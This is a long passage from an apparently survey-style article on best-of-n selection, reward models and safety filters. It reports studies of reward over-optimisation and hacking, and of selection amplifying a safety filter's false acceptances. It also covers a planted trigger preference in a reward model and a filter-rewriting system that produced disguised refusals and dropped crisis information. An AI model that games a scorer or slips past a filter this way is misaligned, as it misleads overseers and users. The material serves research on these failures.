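Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and trained verifiers on 100 sampled solutions per training problem, labelled by whether the final answer was right. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then started to fall. They attributed the fall to wider searches eventually finding wrong solutions that the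 verifier scores highly. They used 100 candidates in most of their tests. Similarly, in machine translation, an exact search for the most probable text can produce a worse translation than a limited search.

This kind of decline is called over-optimisation: true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Measuring it with human ratings is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and recorded the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the average gain in gold score followed

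R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. Because the KL grows with the logarithm of n, the gain declines slowly as n increases. If the peak is at 54 candidates, or 3 nats, the formula implies that best-of-1,000 still gives 84% of the maximum gain, and that the gain reaches zero only at about 440,000 candidates.

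Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection but peaked at almost the same KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fits the results well, so each improvement takes far more data than the last. In both studies, "true" quality is the score of another model, which has its own errors.

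Over-optimisation also occurs with recent reward models and real answer keys. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, with up to 48 candidates. The chosen answers' scores kept rising while their accuracy fell. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report larger drops for an older reward model choosing among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

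Yu and colleagues chose this reward model partly because it was well suited to demonstrating the problem. In a wider survey of 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public sets of 32 answers per question, Gui, Shao and colleagues found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also tested four reward models on GSM8K and MATH-500 with 256 candidates, and found no statistically clear decline when the reward model received both question and answer. When they removed the question, one reward model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256.

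Drawing a modest number of candidates is often safe, but testing with one number of candidates can't guarantee safety with a larger number. For example, a sample of 32 answers gives almost no information about the top 0.1% of scores.

Even a verifier with high average accuracy can be exploited. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this for verifiers used to train models, which is another way of optimising a score. Some verifiers that did better on a fixed set of answers were easier to exploit in training. Some of them accepted wrong answers when empty or garbled characters were added.

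Over-optimisation can also weaken a safety filter if a reranker chooses among the candidates that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes how selection by reward can amplify the filter's false acceptances. Suppose 10% of candidates are harmful, and the filter accepts 5% of the harmful candidates and all of the harmless ones. About 0.55% of accepted candidates are harmful. But if the reward model gives the harmful ones the highest scores, perhaps because they follow the user's request most fully, a system choosing among 100 accepted candidates will show a harmful one more than 40% of the time.

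### Finding the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the scorer tends to have overrated the candidate it scores highest. The hacking threshold is their term for the setting beyond which true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, this threshold is a number of candidates.

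Their method for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true quality ratings. The ratings could come from people or from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune first converts the proxy scores to quantiles. If r(u) is the true quality at quantile u, the best n is where the slope of expected quality is zero:

the integral of r(u) × (1 + n·ln u) × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1 = 0.

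Increasing n makes winners above the quantile e^(−1/n) more likely and those below it less likely. At n = 10, this quantile is about 0.90. The equation holds at the n where the quality gained above this quantile exactly offsets the quality lost below it.

The same idea can set λ, which controls how strongly soft best-of-n favours high scores. In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy that agreed with true reward except among the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test with small trained reward models, tuning λ avoided the decline in true reward where it would otherwise have occurred. Some proxies conflicted with true reward from the start, and for those the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy's scores.

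HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose answers are correct only if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. Best-of-n is then right 61% of the time at n = 3, 5% at n = 50, and 63% at n = 1,000, so its success rate rises, falls and rises again. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a more general rule, that V(n) can't change direction more often than Q does. If quality changes direction only once as the score rises, stopping at the first peak is safe. Otherwise, an auditor should check a wide range of n.

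Gui, Shao and colleagues offer a simpler safeguard that, like HedgeTune, needs labelled answers. They use half of the labelled data to check whether the highest-scoring candidates are worse than average and, if so, to choose a maximum n. They then test that limit on the other half. The results were competitive with soft best-of-n, but the check predicted where a limit would help only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also bases a method on the extremes of the score distribution. On data sets with over-optimisation, that method outperformed standard best-of-n and used much less computation.

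Softer selection only partly solves the problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. A moderate setting did modestly better than always taking the top-scoring action, but no single setting was best for every measure and type of error.

### Is best-of-n itself flawed?

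Theoretical results differ on whether best-of-n is optimal. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by average true reward and assume that scores are close to true rewards on typical samples from the base model, with a root-mean-square error of ε. Best-of-n can make a rare text up to n times as likely as it is under the base model, so it can greatly increase the effect of a few badly wrong scores.

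One analysis compares best-of-n with a better target model whose answers the base model can also produce, though less often. Its bound on best-of-n's shortfall has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more candidates make good answers easier to find. The other grows in proportion to ε√n, where ε measures scoring error, because selection favors answers that are scored too highly. At the best n, the shortfall is on the order of ε^(2/3), and in some constructed cases best-of-n can do no better. The best possible method achieves a shortfall on the order of ε. Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.001, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

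Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, calculates a cutoff from the candidates' scores and accepts a candidate with probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores, so drawing more candidates doesn't make selection more aggressive, and the guarantee holds for any sufficiently large n.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026), Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate instead. They find that best-of-n is nearly optimal by this measure if n is well chosen and the scorer ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly. Win rate, pairwise accuracy and best-of-n all depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, would change the squared error but not the chosen answer.

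The two results are compatible because they use different measures, win rate and average reward. If selection replaces one answer in a hundred with a disastrous one, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, but the average reward may fall a great deal. The average may be the better measure for a medical assistant, but it has less meaning for ordinary conversation, where the only evidence of quality may be which of two answers people prefer. If answers are either right or wrong, the measures are equivalent, and both papers find tuned best-of-n essentially optimal.

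Both papers also agree that too large an n can cause over-optimisation. Sriraman and Block suggest drawing n candidates and choosing at random from the top n/M, where M is fixed. With n = 1,000 and M = 20, the system picks one of the top 50. This is close to passing only the top 5% of scores through a filter, and drawing more candidates doesn't push selection towards more extreme scores. They still expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common, since M also needs tuning. They note that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism or needed fewer samples.

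In April 2026, Yu, Wu and Block proposed another form of pessimism, which they call caution. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base model. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. This assumes that the reward model is least reliable on unusual answers. The table compares caution with the reward model alone, and with a version that ignores the reward and picks the answer with the smallest error.

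| Test | Accuracy | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best at any n | 79.3% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K | At n = 512 | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Best at any n | 11.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| MATH-500 | At n = 512 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Best at any n | 17.3% | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | At n = 512 | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

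The penalty clearly reduced the decline, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on GSM8K problems. But on the other two tests, much of the benefit came from avoiding unusual answers, and the system did better when it ignored the reward model. These experiments used a small base model and mainly one reward model, and the proof that caution improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified case with linear rewards. The method could also reject an exceptionally good answer because it is unusual.

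Best-of-n is hard to tune in practice because finding the right n requires reliable ratings of true quality. Even with such ratings, the same n has to work for many prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation begins for a particular prompt.

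## How do the base model and the scorer shape each other?

An engineer can replace the base model or the scorer separately, but their training is often linked. Developers usually build the scorer from a pretrained language model, may train it on logs that an earlier scorer filtered, and often train the next base model on the scorer's choices. An audit result for one pair of components can therefore become invalid when either component changes, and some of a scorer's influence can remain after an engineer removes it.

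### Values from pretraining

Preference training turns a language model into a reward model by adjusting the weights it already has. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the original model's leanings remain after this training. They compared ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, on 54 versions of a question. Half asked about the greatest thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked about the worst. The possible answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to count agency words, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion words, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship).

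When scoring answers for the greatest thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words, such as "love", higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a good deal. When the team scored the whole vocabulary that the two families share, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Those from Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

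The same split exists before any preference training. Llama 3.2 3B ranks agency words higher by probability than Gemma 2 2B does, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the purely pretrained ones. The tilted distribution from soft best-of-n gives another way to compare two language models. If multiplying each text's probability by e^(λr) turns model 1 into model 2, then

r = (1/λ) × ln(p2/p1) + a constant,

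where p1 and p2 are the two models' probabilities for the text. Any two models therefore imply a reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues weighted this reward by the models' average probability, to ignore words that neither would produce. On the reward that turns Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

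Public reward models also differ in their training data, so the team trained its own, varying only the starting model. With one set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another data set, more data shrank the gap, and the two were close together at roughly 100,000 comparisons. But a reward model based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, had an even stronger communion preference than Gemma's, and its gap with the others remained at the largest data size. Two public reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to generate text.

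The experiments show that two developers can use the same preference data and get scorers with different values. They tested only one-word answers to grand questions, so they don't show how often the inherited preference would decide between two full-length candidates. If the scorer and the base model come from the same family, they may share a leaning, which the scorer is then unlikely to correct.

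Reward models respond to writing style too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with the median for nine others. A response that is unusually probable under a Qwen model, for example, is written in something like Qwen's style. They correlated this measure with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but for particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in score ranks.

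Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model biased towards its own family's style could inflate the scores of a base model from that family. The effect on ordinary best-of-n is probably small, because all the candidates come from one base model and a bonus they share doesn't change their ranking. The bias matters more when a reranker chooses among answers from several models, or when a filter applies one threshold to all of them.

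### Error rates after a model update

A scorer's error rates depend on the candidates it receives, so they can change when the base model does. As the comparison of Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o suggested, unit tests tend to accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.97 between a model's accuracy and the rate at which the tests accepted its wrong programs across 17 models on HumanEval, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. The tests were the same for every model. A likely explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes that affect only unusual inputs, which short test suites rarely cover.

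The explanation is simpler for scorers that output a number. The 19 reward models that Iyengar tested gave higher scores to all of a larger model's answers, right and wrong alike. He compared wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine reward models still did so, which is what chance would produce.

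Suppose an old model's wrong answers score 0 on average and its correct answers score 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.72 accepts 90% of the correct answers and 24% of the wrong ones. If every answer from the new model scores 0.5 higher, the same threshold accepts 96% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores the old rates. The operator needs some labelled answers from the new model to find this adjustment, but doesn't need a new scorer. With unit tests, a program either passes or fails, so the operator has no threshold to adjust and has to write better tests.

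Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change a reranker's choices. A filter's error rates can change with the difficulty of the problems, even if the base model stays the same. Iyengar found that a language model judging software repairs was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones. Using separate error rates for each problem instead of an average cut his forecasting error from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points. If users start asking harder questions, average error rates measured on earlier questions may no longer apply.

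### What filtered logs leave out

Many scorers learn from the behaviour of users, who can react only to what they see. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, uses a small classifier to hide code suggestions that a programmer is unlikely to accept. The classifier learns from records of which suggestions programmers accepted, so it gets no such data about the suggestions it hides.

Suppose programmers would accept 200 of 1,000 long suggestions. The existing filter shows only the 100 it scores highest, and programmers accept 60 of them. The acceptance rate for long suggestions in the log is then 60%, although the true rate is 20%, and programmers would accept under 16% of the 900 hidden suggestions. A new filter trained on this log would show far too many long suggestions once it had to score all of them.

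JetBrains avoids the problem by switching off its existing classifiers while it collects training data, as de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) describe in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. This makes the product noticeably worse for the affected users, so the company can collect only a small training set for the filter. The team suspects the small training set explains why, for PHP, a classifier that decides whether to request a suggestion sometimes did better than the filter, even though the filter has more information.

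Users also adapt to a scorer. In one live test, JetBrains chose a threshold meant to stop about 20% of requests for suggestions, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. de Moor and colleagues attribute the difference to users changing how they worked, which created more opportunities for suggestions. If so, logs from before the change are a poor guide to how users behave after it.

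A less disruptive way to get balanced labels is to show a small random share of the suggestions that the filter would hide. If that share is 5%, each suggestion shown this way can count as 20 in training. A safety filter should not show users dangerous text to collect data, so its operator can instead send a random sample of blocked texts to human reviewers. Their reviews would also reveal how many of the blocks were mistakes.

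### Selection built into the base model

Best-of-n requires generating n times as much text as a single answer. Developers can avoid this by training the base model to write what the scorer would have chosen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the simplest method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The developer typically generates 4 to 64 responses to each prompt, then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response for each one. The developer can then repeat the process. According to the guide, developers train many production models this way.

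In some products, selection at run time is hardly possible. A voice assistant has to start speaking before its answer is complete, but a reranker needs complete candidates. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) therefore moves selection into training. The developers found the assistant's lowest-scoring turns in real dialogues, generated alternatives, and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring alternative over the lowest.

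This kind of training is called distillation, and *BOND* (2024) sets its target as the full distribution of answers that best-of-n would produce. In theory, fine-tuning on winners alone reaches that target. In practice, Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model, because it throws away the information in the losing candidates. They therefore also used the worst candidate for each prompt. Under best-of-n, the log of the probability ratio between the best and worst candidates exceeds the base model's own by an average of

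(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

or about 18 nats at n = 8. Training towards this gap alone has a flaw, since the model can make both candidates less likely as long as the worst one falls further. In their tests, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Combining the two methods solved this. In dialogue tests, the resulting model beat the original about 85% of the time with a single sample, close to the 89% expected from best-of-8.

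*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation can at most match best-of-n on the original model. Developers may therefore distil again from the improved model. If each round copied the selection perfectly, k rounds of best-of-n would match one round of best-of-n^k. Three rounds with eight candidates each would match best-of-512 while generating only 24 candidates per prompt. A rare text could become up to 512 times as likely, and any over-optimisation at n = 512 would end up in the model's weights.

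Such training also spreads the scorer's preferences to topics absent from the training examples. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) altered preference labels for job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes to increasing degrees. They trained reward models on these labels, used each one to pick the best response to each prompt, and fine-tuned base models on the picks. With standard reward models, stronger bias in the labels made OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B match jobs to gender stereotypes more often. It also made the model's film recommendations more stereotyped, although the training data contained none.

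A reward model that adds up weighted scores for a list of specific behaviours passed on little of this bias. The scores covered whether a model treated men and women differently, but not which jobs it gave to each. Gaebler and colleagues also changed the weights for liberal and conservative arguments. The fine-tuned models shifted politically as intended, including on topics left out of training. The range of these shifts was comparable to the spread among existing models.

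Training doesn't always pass on a scorer's preference to the model at full strength. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave a reward model an artificial preference, worth about 0.5 points of reward, for a distinctive kind of response when a document contained a trigger. After reinforcement learning, the corresponding signal in the trained model was only 17–23% as large. The paper links this to the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. The percentage may differ for fine-tuning on selected answers, which often has no such penalty.

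Distillation makes it harder to tell what a scorer has caused. In the earlier product example, best-of-16 raised a recommendation's share of answers from 1% to 15%. A perfectly distilled model produces the recommendation 15% of the time without a scorer. If the developer puts the same scorer back with 16 candidates, the share rises to 92%. Removing the scorer lowers it to 15%, which an auditor could mistake for the base model's natural rate. Only a comparison with the model from before distillation would show that the natural rate is 1%.

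Developers can also train the base model to work with a scorer that will remain in use. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes methods that adjust the model to improve the answer best-of-n returns rather than the average answer. Such a model may do better by writing varied candidates, including some poor ones, because the scorer will discard the poor ones. Comparing the model's output with and without the scorer then makes the scorer look more valuable than it would be with a model trained to work alone.

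### Writing to pass the filter

Some systems rewrite a blocked answer until it passes the filter. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, compared this with ordinary blocking. It used 1,250 prompts written to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, with responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The filter was Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, and people labelled the results. An outcome counted as "useful" if the response was safe and relevant, which could include a well-explained refusal.

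| Where the filter acts | Useful | Harmful response shown | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Prompt | 47.8% | 1.3% | 49.8% |
| Response | 85.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Prompt and response | 45.8% | 1.0% | 52.1% |
| Response, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Filtering prompts lost many safe responses, because the base models already responded safely to most of the prompts the filter blocked. The same filter would look much better with a base model that complied with more harmful requests. The best place to filter also depends on how much harm an operator will tolerate, since filtering both prompts and responses let through the least harm. If the model can take actions, such as sending an email, a check on its final response may come too late.

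The three placements ranked in the same order of usefulness on ToxicChat, a public set of 5,654 prompts, with GPT-5 and a different filter. Everyday traffic is much less harmful, and the differences there were tiny. On 150,454 real inputs, dropping the prompt filter and keeping the response filter reduced the share of safe prompts that ended in a block from 0.118% to 0.093%. The harmful share of displayed responses rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%, according to automatic labels.

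In the rewriting system, small probes classify the intent and subject of the user's request. A 4-billion-parameter model then rewrites the flagged response or writes a refusal suited to the request, and the same filter checks the result once. Of 120 flagged responses, 117 passed after rewriting, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. With this sample size, the true rate of harmful rewrites could still be as high as about 3%. Rewriting did not affect the 30 harmful responses that the filter had missed.

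The rewriting model's instructions came from an automatic search that tried many wordings and scored the results. In the public version of the system, 60% of the score depended on passing the filter, 30% on relevance and 10% on a separate judgement of harmlessness, with penalties for failures such as disguised refusals. A harmless but vague rewrite with half marks for relevance would therefore score 0.85 if it passed the filter, while a harmless and fully relevant one would score 0.4 if it was flagged. Because the search favours instructions that suit one filter, Hu and colleagues say that an operator who changes the filter must collect newly flagged responses, repeat the search and test the whole system again.

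Responses lost content in order to pass the filter. The researchers reviewed 109 examples. The 37 rewritten answers shrank from an average of 382 words to 248, and the 72 responses replaced by refusals shrank from an average of 326 words to 61. The rewrites often replaced details that might trigger the filter with more general language. In a separate analysis of the public system, an automatic judge classed 21% of the supposed rewrites as disguised refusals. The figure was 46% for a version that could not refuse openly, yet that version had the highest usefulness score, because a polite refusal can count as safe and relevant.

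Some responses on subjects close to self-harm lost hotline numbers or other crisis information that had been in the originals. The records don't show how often this happened. It may have happened because crisis information tends to mention suicide or self-harm, which may raise the filter's score. The measures of harm and relevance did not capture the loss, so a response could count as a success yet leave a person in distress without information on where to find help.

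## What did speech recognition, translation, chatbots and code completion already show?

Engineers combined text generators with separate scorers for decades before chat assistants appeared. Researchers analyzed some of those older systems in detail and identified how they failed.

### Speech recognition and the language-model weight

A classic speech recogniser contains two models. The acoustic model estimates how probable the recorded sound would be if the speaker had said a given sentence. The language model estimates how probable the sentence is in general, whatever the recording. By Bayes' rule, the likeliest sentence is the one with the highest product of the two probabilities, or the highest sum of their logarithms. In practice, engineers give the language model a weight α:

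score = ln P(sound | sentence) + α × ln P(sentence)

An acoustic model typically scores about a hundred short slices of sound per second as if they were independent, which exaggerates the differences between sentences' scores. The weight is often around 10 rather than 1 to compensate. Statistical machine translation, the main approach before neural networks, used a similar sum, with a translation model in place of the acoustic model and usually some extra terms.

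A good language model was too slow to score every possible sentence. Many systems therefore made a quick first pass to produce an n-best list, the n highest-scoring sentences, and then used the better model as a reranker to rescore that list.

Suppose a caller to a railway booking line asks for a single to Diss, a small English town. The table shows a made-up three-best list.

| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language-model score | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 10 | Total, α = 40 |
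|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a sing gull to Diss" | −2,080 | −31 | **−2,111** | −2,390 | −3,320 |
| "a single to Diss" | −2,100 | −19 | −2,119 | **−2,290** | −2,860 |
| "a single to Leeds" | −2,220 | −14 | −2,234 | −2,360 | **−2,780** |

If the language model's weight is too low, the system outputs nonsense that matches the sound. If it is too high, the system chooses Leeds even when the caller asked for somewhere else, because more people travel there. The language model's scores don't depend on the recording, so at a high enough weight the system chooses Leeds whenever it is on the list of candidates. A test in which most callers wanted Leeds would barely show the problem.

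Each candidate's total score changes linearly with α, so the winner changes only where two candidates' scores are equal, here at about 1.7 and 24. Developers can calculate these points for many labelled recordings and choose the α that gives the fewest errors. They need to repeat this when they replace either model, because a new model may produce larger or smaller score differences between candidates.

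Adjusting the weights cannot recover a sentence that the first pass left off the list, so engineers also measured the oracle error rate. This is the error rate a system would have if it always picked the best sentence on the list. If a system gets 12% of words wrong and its oracle rate is 5%, better rescoring can remove at most seven percentage points. Removing the other five requires a better or longer list. Coverage measures the same limit for answers that are either right or wrong.

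### Neural translation and the empty sentence

A neural translation model gives every possible translation a probability, and the system looks for the most probable one. It can't check them all, so it normally uses beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few best partial ones at each step. The system can make a search error, where it misses the most probable translation, or a model error, where the most probable translation is a bad one. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) observes that beam search is so simple that search errors seem like the obvious cause of bad translations.

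Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated search errors from model errors with a search that always finds the model's highest-scoring translation. Adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so once the search has found one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that scores lower. They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model.

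| Search | BLEU | Top-scoring translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation with the highest score contained no words. The ordinary system worked only because its search failed to find these empty translations.

This can happen because a translation's probability shrinks with each added word. If a model gives each word of a good 30-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000, so an empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores higher. A good 20-word translation, at about 1 in 1,250, would still beat the empty one. This fits the results, in which the top-scoring translation was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. A system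 that sampled translations according to these probabilities would hardly ever produce an empty one, so the probabilities may be reasonably accurate and still be a poor measure of quality.

Simple fixes helped only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many came out only slightly longer than that. Dividing the log probability by the length worked better. They could run this only on the shorter half of the sentences, where it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, but a plain beam of 10 scored 37.0. Exact search reached 37.9 when they gave it the length of the human translation, so the model was good at ranking translations of the right length. A larger and better model still scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences.

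A modest increase in search would not have exposed the defect. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the top-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. An auditor who uses only as much search as the product does is testing the scorer and the search together, and has to search much harder to find the scorer's own defects.

### Smart Reply and the pull of common answers

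Google's Smart Reply suggested three short answers to an email, which the user could send with one tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) reported in *Smart Reply* that it helped write 10% of all mobile replies in Inbox, a Gmail app. A small neural network first decided whether an email should get suggestions, and about 11% did. A larger network then scored replies from a fixed set. To build this set, the team took frequent sentences from real emails, grouped them by intent (such as thanking or declining), and had people check the groups.

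The larger network estimated how probable each reply was, given the email. Because some replies are common everywhere, they scored well for almost any message. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten top-scoring replies were nine variants of yes and one "What time?". The system made three corrections:

1. It lowered the scores of replies that suit a wide range of emails, which pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten.
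2. It went down the ranking and skipped any reply with the same intent as one it had already picked.
3. If the top two included a clear yes and the top three had no negative reply, it ran the network again on negative replies only and put the best one in third place.

The final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

The first correction is closely related to the language-model weight. Suppose the penalty subtracts β times the log of a reply's overall probability. By Bayes' rule,

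ln P(reply | email) − β × ln P(reply) = ln P(email | reply) + (1 − β) × ln P(reply) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every reply to that email. So a penalty of this form turns down the weight on how common a reply is, from 1 to 1 − β.

Kannan and colleagues also ranked replies only by how common they were, ignoring the email. This put the user's actual reply in the top ten 32% of the time, compared with 48% for the neural network. Such a ranking is the extreme case of a weight that overrides the input, and it still got two-thirds as many hits. A respectable average score is therefore weak evidence that a scorer makes much use of the input.

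In a live experiment on users, showing the three highest-scoring replies without the diversity rules lowered the click rate by about 7.5% in relative terms. This is good evidence that the best set of suggestions differs from the suggestions with the best individual scores. The experiment didn't test the second and third corrections separately. The team made the third partly on principle, because they thought users should have a real choice. They suggested that the network scored refusals low because people rarely write them bluntly. Scoring replies by how likely people are to write them can therefore produce a poor menu even when the scores are accurate.

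### LaMDA's filter and ranking formula

LaMDA, a Google chatbot with up to 137 billion parameters, used one model both to write candidate responses and to score them (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). After the model wrote a response, the system added the name of a quality, such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and read the probability the model gave each possible rating. This took only a few extra tokens per quality. The model learned to score responses from crowdworkers' ratings of about 121,000 turns of conversation for quality and 48,000 for safety.

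The system handled each turn in this order:

1. The model wrote several candidate responses.
2. The system discarded any candidate whose predicted safety was below a threshold.
3. It ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).
4. It took the top candidate. In the full version, the model could then look up facts and revise the response before the user saw it.

The weight of 3 matters a great deal. Three made-up candidates illustrate this: a bland one, a good one and a witty one that makes little sense.

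| Candidate | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Equal weights | LaMDA's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Good | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.95 | **3.65** |
| Witty nonsense | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | **2.10** | 2.90 |

Ranking by sensibleness alone would pick the bland response. In an earlier Google study, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scored 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models.

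The next table shows the percentage of the largest model's responses that crowdworkers judged to have each quality. The safety test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe responses.

| System | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 |
| With quality and safety training, filter and ranking | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 |
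| Full LaMDA, with fact lookup | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 |

With the extra training, filter and ranking, the share of safe responses rose from 88.0% to 95.2%. Increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters without the extra training had raised it only from 84.8% to 88.0%. Even the 2-billion-parameter version reached 93.8% with the training, filter and ranking.

These figures compare two complete systems, so they can't show how much the filter contributed. Thoppilan and colleagues had also used the scorers to select 800,000 of 2.5 million turns and trained the model on them, which changed the candidates it produced. The pretrained model also had a reranker, which chose among 16 candidates by their probability and length. Isolating the filter's effect would have required running the new model with the filter switched off.

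In a demonstration in which Google's LaMDA recommended music, the system ranked responses higher if they contained YouTube links. Only a note on the demonstration mentions this. A user who noticed how often the chatbot recommended videos on YouTube, another Google service, could not have told whether the model or the ranking was responsible.

### Redwood Research's story filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a filter that would almost never fail. The researchers used a language model that continued fan fiction by one sentence, and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. If the classifier blocked a sentence, the system generated another.

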